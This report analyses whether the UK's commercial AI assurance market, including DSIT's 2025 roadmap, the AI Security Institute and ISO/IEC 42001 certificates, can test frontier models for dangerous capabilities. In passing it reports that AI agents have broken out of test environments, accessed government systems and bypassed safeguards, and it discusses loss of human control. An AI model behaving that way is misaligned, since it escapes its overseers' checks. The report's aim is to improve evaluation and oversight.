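# Whether the UK AI assurance market can address frontier model risks

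## Two systems for checking AI in the UK

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The British government uses the term for services ranging from advice on a company's AI policy to a technical test of a single program.

The UK has two systems for checking AI, which have developed largely separately. One is a commercial market of firms that audit, certify and advise on AI for paying clients, which a government programme is trying to expand and improve. The other is a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own staff test frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level available at the time. The same general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*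 (2026) contrasts general-purpose models with conventional tools, which perform one specific task.

The MPs also listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims. Less than two weeks later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails". One of these, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI is a single institute, while the market has hundreds of firms that might do this checking. It is far from clear whether any of these firms could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, or what they would need to try.

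### The assurance programme

The programme began in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In November 2024 DSIT published its first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which did the survey's economic analysis, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, employed about 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy.

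Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and most of the 84 were small or very small. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Here, a private assurer is a commercial or non-profit organisation, outside both government and the developer, that checks an AI system, model or company. A developer counts only when it checks somebody else's system. The count leaves out charities, universities and research organisations, some of which do this work.

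In 2024, AI assurance suppliers sold two main kinds of product and service: advice, training and procedures; and technical tools for assessing AI systems. Specialist firms' customers were mainly in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. A current example is Disseqt AI, which will work with the Indian finance company CRED on ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions by itself, such as searching files and then sending messages.

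The government's main plan for this market is DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (the Roadmap), published on 3 September 2025. In June 2026, the government started a consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the trade association techUK, reports that the consortium is now working on the assurance profession and that the National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement.

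### The AI Security Institute

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In its first year, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it concentrated on testing whether models could help people misuse chemistry, biology or hacking, how they affect individuals and society, whether they could act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and how well their safeguards hold up. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

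AISI depends on promises that companies made voluntarily around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, because it is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Early on, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models. The institute later tested several models before release. In October 2026 Narayan said that the government had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain" that access, which suggests that it could be lost.

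### Who runs them now

Both bodies belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. On 30 November, the outdated website footer beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed AISI in DSIT.

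The government does not appear to have said publicly whether the Cabinet Office or the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now runs the assurance programme. The Cabinet Office did not mention the programme when it shared out DSIT's work, and the Roadmap's web page still carries DSIT's name. In the trade press, Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the new department. But Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office in September to MPs who had written to him about AI regulation. He may simply have picked one of two letterheads, since he holds his post jointly in both departments, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* explains.

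### What an assurer does

Suppose a recruitment company buys a tool that reads CVs and scores applicants. The tool's maker wrote software around another company's frontier model and pays that company for each request. The recruitment company is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, often one built on another company's model. Four different checks could apply somewhere in this chain (the figures are invented).

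A *bias audit* checks whether the tool treats groups of people differently. The auditor gives it the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching qualifications. If the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women, the women's shortlisting rate is 70% of the men's, and the auditor looks for the cause.

A *performance test* checks whether the tool does its job and how often it fails. The assurer takes 500 CVs that experienced recruiters have already read and counts how often the tool records the applicant's qualifications correctly. If it gets 460 right, its accuracy is 92%, and the 40 mistakes are worth reading one by one.

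A *management-system certificate* attests that the company that makes the tool has a sensible procedure for AI risk and follows it. A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles and procedures for handling a matter such as AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. The certifier reads the policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records, for example to see whether somebody reviewed each complaint within the time the policy allows. Certification attests that a person, product or process meets a standard, while accreditation attests that the certifier is competent to judge.

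A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether the underlying model can do something that would enable serious harm. AISI often uses a "capture the flag" exercise for this. Testers give the model a set of software tools and instruct it to find a "flag" hidden in a practice computer system. Finding the flag takes the skills a real intruder would need, and a program can score the attempt.

A bias audit or performance test checks a product, a certificate checks a company, and a dangerous-capability evaluation checks a model. Passing one does not guarantee passing the others. A well-run company can make a biased tool, and an accurate tool can be built on a model that can break into computers.

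### Three kinds of frontier risk

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. Among misuse risks, AISI has given most weight to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, because they could do so much damage. A model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would find, so AISI sometimes runs "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

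A model can also cross the boundaries its developer or user has set while it carries out a task, even when nobody intends any harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recorded that agents had already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Engineers can find and fix the fault when an agent strays outside a test, but nobody would be in a position to fix a loss of control. The evidence also differs, because loss of control is a forecast. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,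 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

Dangerous-capability evaluations are most directly relevant to misuse. The other two risks also depend on what a model tends to do with its abilities. Alignment evaluations examine this by testing whether a model pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users set.

### Why checking one use is not enough

The CV tool sends the model only CVs, so a clean bias audit and a high accuracy score are no evidence either way about whether the model could find a flaw in a server. Even within cyber security, AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas, and concluded that a weak result in one was not enough to judge how much the model might help in the others.

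Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers rewrite the instructions, give the model extra training on the kind of task in question, or build software around it that lets it browse the internet, manage files and retry after errors. A maker of recruitment software has no reason to do any of this to test for hacking ability. Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if testers tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

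Testing is also complicated by the fact that developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses may still be capable of carrying them out. Testers can try to bypass the safeguards, or the developer can give them access to a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse.

Checking only how AI is used is reasonable for some harms but misses others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) sets out the British policy that regulators should concentrate on how AI is used in real contexts. This works for the CV tool, because anyone it wrongs will be a job applicant, and a regulator or auditor who understands recruitment is well placed to notice. But a person who wants help with a cyberattack will reach the same model by another route, which is outside the recruitment company's audit. A model can also cross its limits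 during the developer's own tests, before there is any product to audit.

### Access, expertise and incentives

Whether a private assurer could do the work that AISI does depends on three conditions.

The developer controls how much access a tester gets, and when. With black-box access, a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Timing matters because a test before release can still change the decision to release the model. DSIT found in 2024 that limited access to information about emerging models was already restricting the supply of third-party assurance, and the MPs heard in 2026 that independent evaluators still have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

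The expertise required includes skill in elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, and knowledge of the harm in question, which may be secret for biology or cyber security. AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, plus time for checking and reporting. A standard round with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks. The deepest round takes several weeks and uses full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model's abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. There is little sign that customers in the assurance market have been asking for such work. In DSIT's survey, 94% of industry respondents knew of performance testing and 35% knew of red-teaming, though these figures measure buyers' knowledge and are not direct evidence of sellers' skill. AISI considered the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and said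 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the upper limit of a model's abilities.

An assurer's incentives depend on who pays it, who chooses it, and what happens to it after an unwelcome finding. According to DSIT's evidence, most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation, which gives them more use for a clean report than a thorough one. Frontier developers also face commercial pressures, and at present each judges whether its own systems meet safety thresholds, which differ between companies. AISI does not need a developer's fee, but it does need the developer's goodwill to get access to the model. A private firm that a developer hired to test its model would depend on that developer for both the fee and access.

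## The 2025 assurance roadmap and its treatment of frontier models

The government has been trying to build an assurance market since 2021, when few businesses used general-purpose models. Frontier models entered its plans gradually, and mostly as a reason for more research.

### The papers before the Roadmap

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the first assurance roadmap in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It hoped that AI assurance would grow into an industry like accountancy or cyber security, with an accountable profession. That is still the main idea in British policy five years later.

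The *Introduction to AI assurance* followed in February 2024. By then general-purpose models were in wide use and AISI was three months old, but the guide was for companies that wanted to know where to start. DSIT described it as an accessible explanation of assurance methods and technical standards, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses.

In November 2024 DSIT announced AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool that condenses ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a US risk-management framework into a baseline of good organisational practice. The department hoped eventually to make it part of government procurement, so that public buyers could use the results when choosing suppliers. Because the tool covers a company's own organisation, a company that builds products on another developer's frontier model could complete the assessment honestly without learning what that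 model can do.

The market survey DSIT published the same month dealt more directly with the most capable models. In it, DSIT noted that the government intended to put binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It also argued that outsiders should be able to scrutinise public-facing services, including publicly accessible large language models, and that independent assurers had an important role in this. One of its four promised actions was for its assurance team to work with AISI on new techniques, with extra money for AISI's grants.

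DSIT also explained that private assurers find this work hard because, without information about how a developer makes a model, they lack what they need to build tools to test it. Developers have this information, which may be why they are the largest group of suppliers in the market. The department doubted that assurance from developers was enough, because they may lack legal, ethical and sociological expertise and may accept more risk than the people who use their systems would. Members of the public in its focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. DSIT therefore wanted independent assurers, but recognised that they would need information only developers could provide.

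### Four barriers and four remedies

DSIT had promised the Roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it eight months late. It identified four barriers to third-party assurance and matched each with an action. It also discussed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks whether certifiers and laboratories are competent.

| Barrier | What DSIT found | What DSIT decided to do |
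|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers cannot easily tell good services from bad, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance | Bring together a consortium to build an AI assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics |
| Skills | Assurers struggle to hire people who combine machine learning with law, governance and standards, and rely on training their own | Write a skills and competencies framework with the consortium |
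| Access to information | Clients hold information back because of confidentiality or security worries, or because they do not know what an assurer needs | Map what each kind of service needs, then write best-practice guidelines |
| Innovation | Assurers lack insight into how developers build AI, there are few places for joint research, and the market gives firms little reason to invest in it | Set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund |

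The evidence on quality included a World Privacy Forum report that found faulty metrics in about 38% of the AI governance tools it examined. That figure includes tools that only mentioned a faulty metric, so the share that would mislead a buyer may be lower.

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors who assess governance depend more on leadership and strategy, while those who do technical assessments need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Every auditor needs to understand risks, regulation and the sector they are auditing. These are sensible requirements for checking the recruitment company's CV tool, but a team that tests a frontier model for hacking ability also needs people who can break into computers themselves and are good at elicitation, and the department's list includes neither skill.

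DSIT was more ambitious on access. It listed the information an assurer might need, from governance documents to training data, the algorithm and the model's weights, and accepted that some services require full white-box access. It also cited a pilot in which AISI, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined created a secure enclave, a protected environment for evaluating a model.

DSIT's response only partly addresses this problem, though, because the guidelines it planned are for "firms using assurance services", which are the assurers' clients. If the maker of the CV tool hires an assurer, the maker can share everything it has, but it does not have the weights of the underlying frontier model or the results of the developer's own safety tests. The guidelines would affect the developer only if it hired an assurer itself. DSIT said it would later look for ways to put the guidelines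 into practice, but did not name any.

### Why the government chose to certify people

DSIT considered three ways of showing buyers that an assurer is good. If a firm offered to test whether models can hack into computers, professional certification would involve an examiner confirming that its testers had the right knowledge. Under process certification, an outside body would approve the testers' procedure. Under accreditation, UKAS would assess whether the firm as a whole was competent and impartial. Product certification would confirm that the model or the CV tool itself met a standard. DSIT excluded this from its work without giving a reason, but said its approach would complement a product scheme if one emerged.

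The department preferred professional certification for the near term because it had several objections to certifying processes. The relevant standards were new and few firms had adopted them. Certification can also be slow and expensive enough to deter firms. Many had opted out of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took an average of six months to a year. Assurers often combine methods differently for each client, which makes any one method hard to certify. A certified method can also become outdated as good practice changes. This last objection is especially strong for frontier models, because testers have to revise their elicitation methods as models learn to use new tools.

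DSIT thought that assurance services were too varied for a single set of accreditation requirements. It suggested that the most feasible option would be to certify the assurer's own management system. UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. For a buyer of hacking tests, a management-system certificate would be weak evidence of their quality, since a firm can run mediocre tests and still document them well.

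DSIT acknowledged that professional certification depends on courses and qualifications that mostly do not exist yet, and that the boundaries of the profession are unclear. It therefore proposed to start with auditing, which is relatively mature. A professional certificate would be evidence of a frontier tester's expertise, but the tester would still need the developer's permission for access. A code of ethics could improve incentives, for instance by requiring members to disclose who paid them, although the planned code is voluntary.

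The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) noted in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that existing standards such as ISAE 3000 can apply to AI assurance, though it accepted that their sufficiency is debated. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. It covers independence, evidence and reporting, and requires the assurer to have suitable criteria to judge against. Frontier AI has no agreed criteria, since each developer sets its own safety thresholds. An assurer could still use the standard to report on whether a developer had kept to its own thresholds, which would be worth knowing even if the thresholds were poor.

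Leaving out product certification makes more sense for frontier models than for the products built on them. AISI considered the science too young to certify a system as safe, so a safety mark on a frontier model could easily mislead people. It is easier to measure how accurately a product such as a CV tool reads qualifications. A mark on such a product would also suit the public, because people in DSIT's focus groups did not always want to understand assurance in depth and looked for shortcuts such as kitemarks and familiar brands.

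### Whether the programme covers only bias and management

People often describe the assurance programme as covering bias, transparency and management systems, which would leave frontier risks entirely to AISI. Ministers have encouraged this view. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government said that AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, while the assurance work was meant to help the country adopt AI "safely and responsibly across the economy".

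The programme's early spending also fits the description. Through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, DSIT awarded over £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI systems for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

But the Roadmap is hard to reconcile with it. DSIT wrote there that AI which matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely to emerge in the near future, and that the country needed new assurance methods to prepare. It created the Innovation Fund to address "the risks posed by highly capable AI systems". It also explained that AISI could not do the whole job because its scope is security risks from advanced AI and evaluations by developers, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the final deployer. The phrase about evaluations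 by developers is puzzling, since AISI runs its own tests. But DSIT expected private assurers to deal with highly capable AI in the parts of the chain that AISI does not reach.

The common description is therefore wrong about what the government wanted, though it is closer to the truth about what the programme had delivered by the end of 2026. It is also partly a result of vague drafting. The body of the Roadmap does not use the words "frontier" or "general-purpose", and DSIT did not define "highly capable". Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon would count as work on highly capable AI, but so would testing whether a bank's customer-service agent gives correct answers, if the agent runs on a strong enough model. The Roadmap does not mention weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of control, and none of its four actions gave AISI a role, whereas joint work with AISI was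 a separate action in 2024.

### The £11 million fund

DSIT said the first round of the fund would open for applications in spring 2026. On the day DSIT published its *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), ministers told Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include financial services, life sciences and defence. This focus directs money towards uses of AI in particular industries, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations of general-purpose models do not belong to any one industry.

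Most of the £11 million Innovation Fund seems to have gone to one recipient before any round opened. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), published on 7 January, announced a contract worth £10.5 million, or £12.6 million with VAT, for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to set up the new Centre over four years from April 2026. NPL received the contract directly, without competition. It called the Centre "a cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also treats the contract as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 is left for others, roughly what the government spent on the bias challenge. The government does not appear to have explained how the contract relates to the fund.

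There is no public sign that assurance firms have received anything directly from the fund. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of national AI policies listed no awards in its entry on the fund, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), when an analyst updated it in late July. In September the trade association techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", according to its *One year on* (2026). In its invitation to the Centre's November launch, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promised to tell guests about "future funding and support opportunities". NPL may therefore pass some of its money on to firms, but nobody has published terms for applying.

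### What the Centre and the consortium have produced

NPL is the UK's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. It is an unusual choice for an AI programme, but a defensible one because much AI testing is poor measurement. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a hacking exercise. The estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Two competent firms could test the same model and report very different results by chance alone. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%. NPL wants the Centre to work on quantifying this kind of uncertainty and on defining what a test measures.

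Better statistics would help frontier testers, but would not solve their hardest problem, which is error that affects every attempt. A confidence interval covers only chance differences between attempts. If the testers gave the model bad tools, its score would be lower on every attempt, and a hundred attempts would produce a precise estimate that was still too low.

The Centre's contract gives it four tasks: helping others to create new testing tools, running research on good practice and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", supporting companies that are developing assurance products, and sharing knowledge across the sector. Its first public step was a call for evidence, open from September to 9 October 2026. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the answers will help the Centre decide which testing problems to tackle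 first. Crick, a professor who writes about digital policy, describes what is needed mainly from the position of somebody deciding whether an AI system suits a particular use, who has to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in a different setting.

The formal launch was planned for 10 November, with talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols. NPL had invited AISI's deputy director for strategy, Oliver Jones, to join a panel on measurement science, and a founder of Advai, a London firm that tests the robustness and security of AI, to join another. The government's keynote speaker was Catherine Page, a deputy director at the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade who leads its work on AI adoption across the economy. Her place on the programme may indicate who now runs assurance policy.

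BCS chairs the consortium, and techUK runs its industry advisory group. The members include NPL and the Chartered Quality Institute, the professional body for quality managers. The institute's chief executive said in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that he wanted AI assurance to rest on established principles of quality management. Those principles help make an organisation consistent, but they are less useful for testing the limits of what a model can do.

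In its first year the consortium has to write the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. According to techUK, all three were still under way in September. The first year ends in June 2027, so the work is not late, but assurers were still waiting for the promised documents a year after the Roadmap.

The map matters most for frontier models. In June, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by techUK, described it as covering the information that assurers need "from their clients", which repeats the limitation in the Roadmap. The consortium could still widen it to include the information that a company building on a frontier model should be able to get from the model's developer. techUK also wrote that NPL and AISI would "anchor" the work on innovation and measurement, so AISI does have a part in the programme, though nobody has published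 a description of its duties.

### What the market figures count

In the Roadmap, DSIT also gave a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", in addition to the 524 suppliers and the 84 specialists among them. It attributed this figure to the same November 2024 analysis, but the published paper contains only the other two. DSIT did not explain the difference. The 161 may exclude foreign companies that sell assurance in the UK, or it may reflect a stricter view of how much assurance work makes a company an assurance firm.

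The £1.01 billion is gross value added, the value of what the firms produce minus the cost of what they buy to produce it. The specialists account for £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each on average. The other 440 firms average about £1.5 million, presumably because assurance is a sideline for many of them.

The two forecasts for 2035 rest on different assumptions. According to DSIT, the market would grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remained. That is about 18% a year. The Roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion requires about 30% a year and depends on the removal of barriers to widespread AI adoption. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, since there is more to check when companies use more AI. The larger forecast is therefore mostly a forecast about AI use, and eleven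 years is a long time to expect any market to grow by 30% a year.

None of these figures measures how many firms could test a frontier model. Frontier Economics sorted the firms by type of business, and a company that advises on AI policy counts the same as one that tests models by attacking them. A count of firms able to test frontier models would include only those with staff who can do elicitation, knowledge of biology or cyber security, and a developer willing to give them access. The market could grow eighteenfold without adding any such firms if the growth came from bias audits, certificates and advice.

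### What buyers know to ask for

DSIT's online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, run by the consultancy DG Cities, is better evidence about demand. Almost all were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer were familiar with bias audits (62%) and conformity assessments (61%), which check a system against set requirements. The fewest were familiar with red-teaming (35%) and model cards (37%), the short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits.

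Businesses were already using the best-known methods before they bought any AI. A leader who knows what a compliance audit is may never have commissioned one for an AI system, so the high percentages probably overstate how much experience businesses have with AI assurance. The low figure for red-teaming is more informative, because clients are unlikely to order a service they have not heard of.

Public concern about AI risks does not create much demand for assurance either. In the survey and in interviews with 30 senior leaders, industry focused on physical, economic and psychological harm. Members of the public worried about harm in high-risk settings, job losses and the loss of human connection. DSIT concluded that businesses cannot clearly tell from consumers' choices which risks matter most.

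Demand has probably risen since then. techUK reported in 2026 that investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers were considering it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams were beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, so it has an interest in describing a growing market. The customers it describes are mostly buyers of finished AI systems in fields such as defence, finance, health and justice. They want independent evidence that they can trust the system they are paying for, and few of them deal with the company that trained the model inside it.

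## An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by a frontier developer

Frontier developers already buy one of the assurance market's products, the ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificate. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman Compliance, an American audit firm. Schellman held accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which accredits certifiers in North America much as UKAS does in Britain.

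Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. Schellman's job was to check that Anthropic had a system for testing and monitoring its models, while Anthropic remained responsible for the testing itself. A customer could easily misread Anthropic's description as meaning that an outside body had checked how Claude behaves.

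### Who holds one and what it covers

Every certificate has a scope, a short statement of which products or activities the certifier examined, and it can be narrow. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, has a certificate limited to the management system behind its own AI products. Some of those products run on other companies' models, and a buyer learns nothing from the certificate about the developers of those models.

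Anthropic's announcement does not state the certificate's scope. It mentions only "our AI management system" and directs readers to the company's compliance website, the Trust Center, for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either, and its date, 21 October 2025, is the date of the listing. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the standard among its credentials in a help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The scope probably covers those products. It is less clear whether it also covers the teams that train new models and test them for dangerous abilities, whose work matters more for frontier risks.

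Anthropic described itself as "one of the first frontier AI labs" to achieve this certification. Google Cloud announced its own certificate slightly earlier, on 18 December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google's certification now covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. The list contains only products and does not include Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models.

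OpenAI makes the broadest claim. Its *Security & privacy* displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and describes a management system that covers the company's consumer and business products and its models, but does not name a certifier or give a date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products its auditors have examined under which frameworks, does not list the standard.

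Other large companies hold certificates for particular services or models. Microsoft has one for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it sells access to AI models, and IBM has one for its open-source Granite models. Schellman also certified Amazon's cloud business, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*.

### What the standard requires

The standard's requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow a cycle that quality managers call Plan-Do-Check-Act, as Schellman explains. The planning clauses require a company to define what its management system covers, get senior managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and make sure its staff are competent. It then has to carry out those plans, check the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and correct what went wrong.

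Two of the assessments are relevant to frontier risks. In the *risk assessment*, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, and compares the results with its criteria. In the *impact assessment*, it considers the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. Using a model to break into a computer is a foreseeable misuse, so a frontier developer that followed the standard properly could not ignore it. But the standard gives no method for measuring how much the model helps the intruder, and sets no limit on how much help is acceptable.

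Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are safeguards or procedures that a company can adopt. 365agents, a vendor of AI voice agents, maps its own procedures to all 38 of them in its document *ISO/IEC 42001*. The controls cover areas such as data, the life cycle of AI systems, information for outsiders, and relationships with suppliers and customers. One control involves documenting how the company verifies that an AI system works and what criteria it uses. Another involves a plan for telling users about incidents.

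The company compares its own controls with the annex and writes a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving any out. According to Google Cloud, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so a recruitment software company and a frontier developer can both use it. This flexibility also means that two certified companies may have done very different amounts of safety work.

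### How the audit runs

*ISO 42001 Certification Readiness*, a guide for British organisations, describes a certification audit in two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents, then conduct interviews and sample records to check how the company puts them into practice. They want evidence that the management system has been operating for some time, so the guide advises companies against rushing to build one.

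Auditors record a nonconformity when the company has not met a requirement. The company has to correct a major nonconformity before the certifier can issue the certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. If Anthropic's certificate dates from about the time of the announcement, its surveillance audits fall around the start of 2026 and 2027, and its renewal around the start of 2028.

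Auditors who check a sample of records are more likely to find recurring errors than rare ones. Suppose a developer has 400 records of safety tests and nobody signed 20 of them. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one unsigned record. If only one record is faulty, the chance of finding it falls to 5%. Missing one faulty record is acceptable when the worst outcome is unanswered complaints, but a single bad decision about a frontier model could do great harm.

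EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality management under a different standard, ISO 9001, and notes the limits of sampling on the certificate itself. It adds that the certificate offers no assurance about how well Google performs. Most announcements by certified companies are less candid about such limits.

### Questions the auditor can answer

In a hypothetical example, a developer has decided to restrict access to any model that completes at least eight of the ten steps in a simulated break-in. Its testers give a new model 20 attempts, the model never gets past step five, and the developer releases it.

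An auditor should be able to tell from the records of this decision whether the developer set the threshold before it saw the results, whether all 20 attempts took place, and whether somebody with the authority to approve the release did so. An approval dated a week after the release would be a real failure.

But the auditor does not run the model. If the testers had given the model better software tools, it might have reached step nine, and the records would be in equally good order. The developer may also have correctly applied a threshold that is wrong, since a model that can complete four steps might already be a great help to a criminal who can do the other six.

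| Frontier question | What the company needs under the standard | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete a cyberattack? | Documented tests, with criteria for judging the results | Whether the company ran the tests as documented |
| Is the capability threshold right? | Its own criteria for acceptable risk | Whether the criteria exist and the company applied them |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | Competent staff, with evidence of their competence | Whether the evidence exists and looks adequate |
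| Does the model stay within its limits? | Monitoring of the system in use | Whether the monitoring takes place and somebody acts on it |
| Did the company deal properly with an incident? | A record of the incident, its cause and the correction | Whether it did so for the incidents in the sample |

The auditor's answers are most useful in the last row, because handling an incident well depends largely on procedure. In the other rows, the auditor's answers are about the company's conduct, while the frontier questions are about the model or how much danger is acceptable.

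A good auditor could ask harder questions than the table implies. One who understood elicitation would see that 20 attempts with poor tools was a weak test, and could question whether the testers were competent. Schellman has staff with relevant expertise, since it also sells security testing, and Schellman's *ISO 42001* mentions that the firm coordinates its AI work with red-teaming experts. But an auditor who asked why the threshold was eight steps would have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

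Certifiers also may not give a client company-specific consultancy or recommend specific solutions for its AI systems. This conflict-of-interest rule is in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board uses to assess such bodies, reproduces it. The rule is sensible, because a certifier that designed a client's tests would later be auditing its own work. It also means that a certifier who thinks the hacking tests are weak can record a nonconformity if they breach a requirement, but cannot show the developer how to improve them.

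### The case for the certificate

The certificate still has some value to people who worry about frontier risks. Examining a developer more closely requires records of which version of a model its staff tested, what they found, who approved the release and what happened after earlier failures. Without them, even a willing company would struggle to answer an outside evaluator's questions. Audits of whole AI companies at the higher assurance levels that some researchers have proposed would need the same records.

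Clear responsibilities matter as well. When a tester finds that a model can do something alarming, it helps if the company has already decided who can stop the release. Annex A also includes a process for staff to report concerns.

The certificate has stronger institutional backing than any test of a frontier model. An accreditor supervises the certifier, the certifier audits the developer every year, and customers can check a certificate's status in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes an independent committee to safeguard the firm's impartiality and a policy for suspending certificates. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, so these arrangements reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

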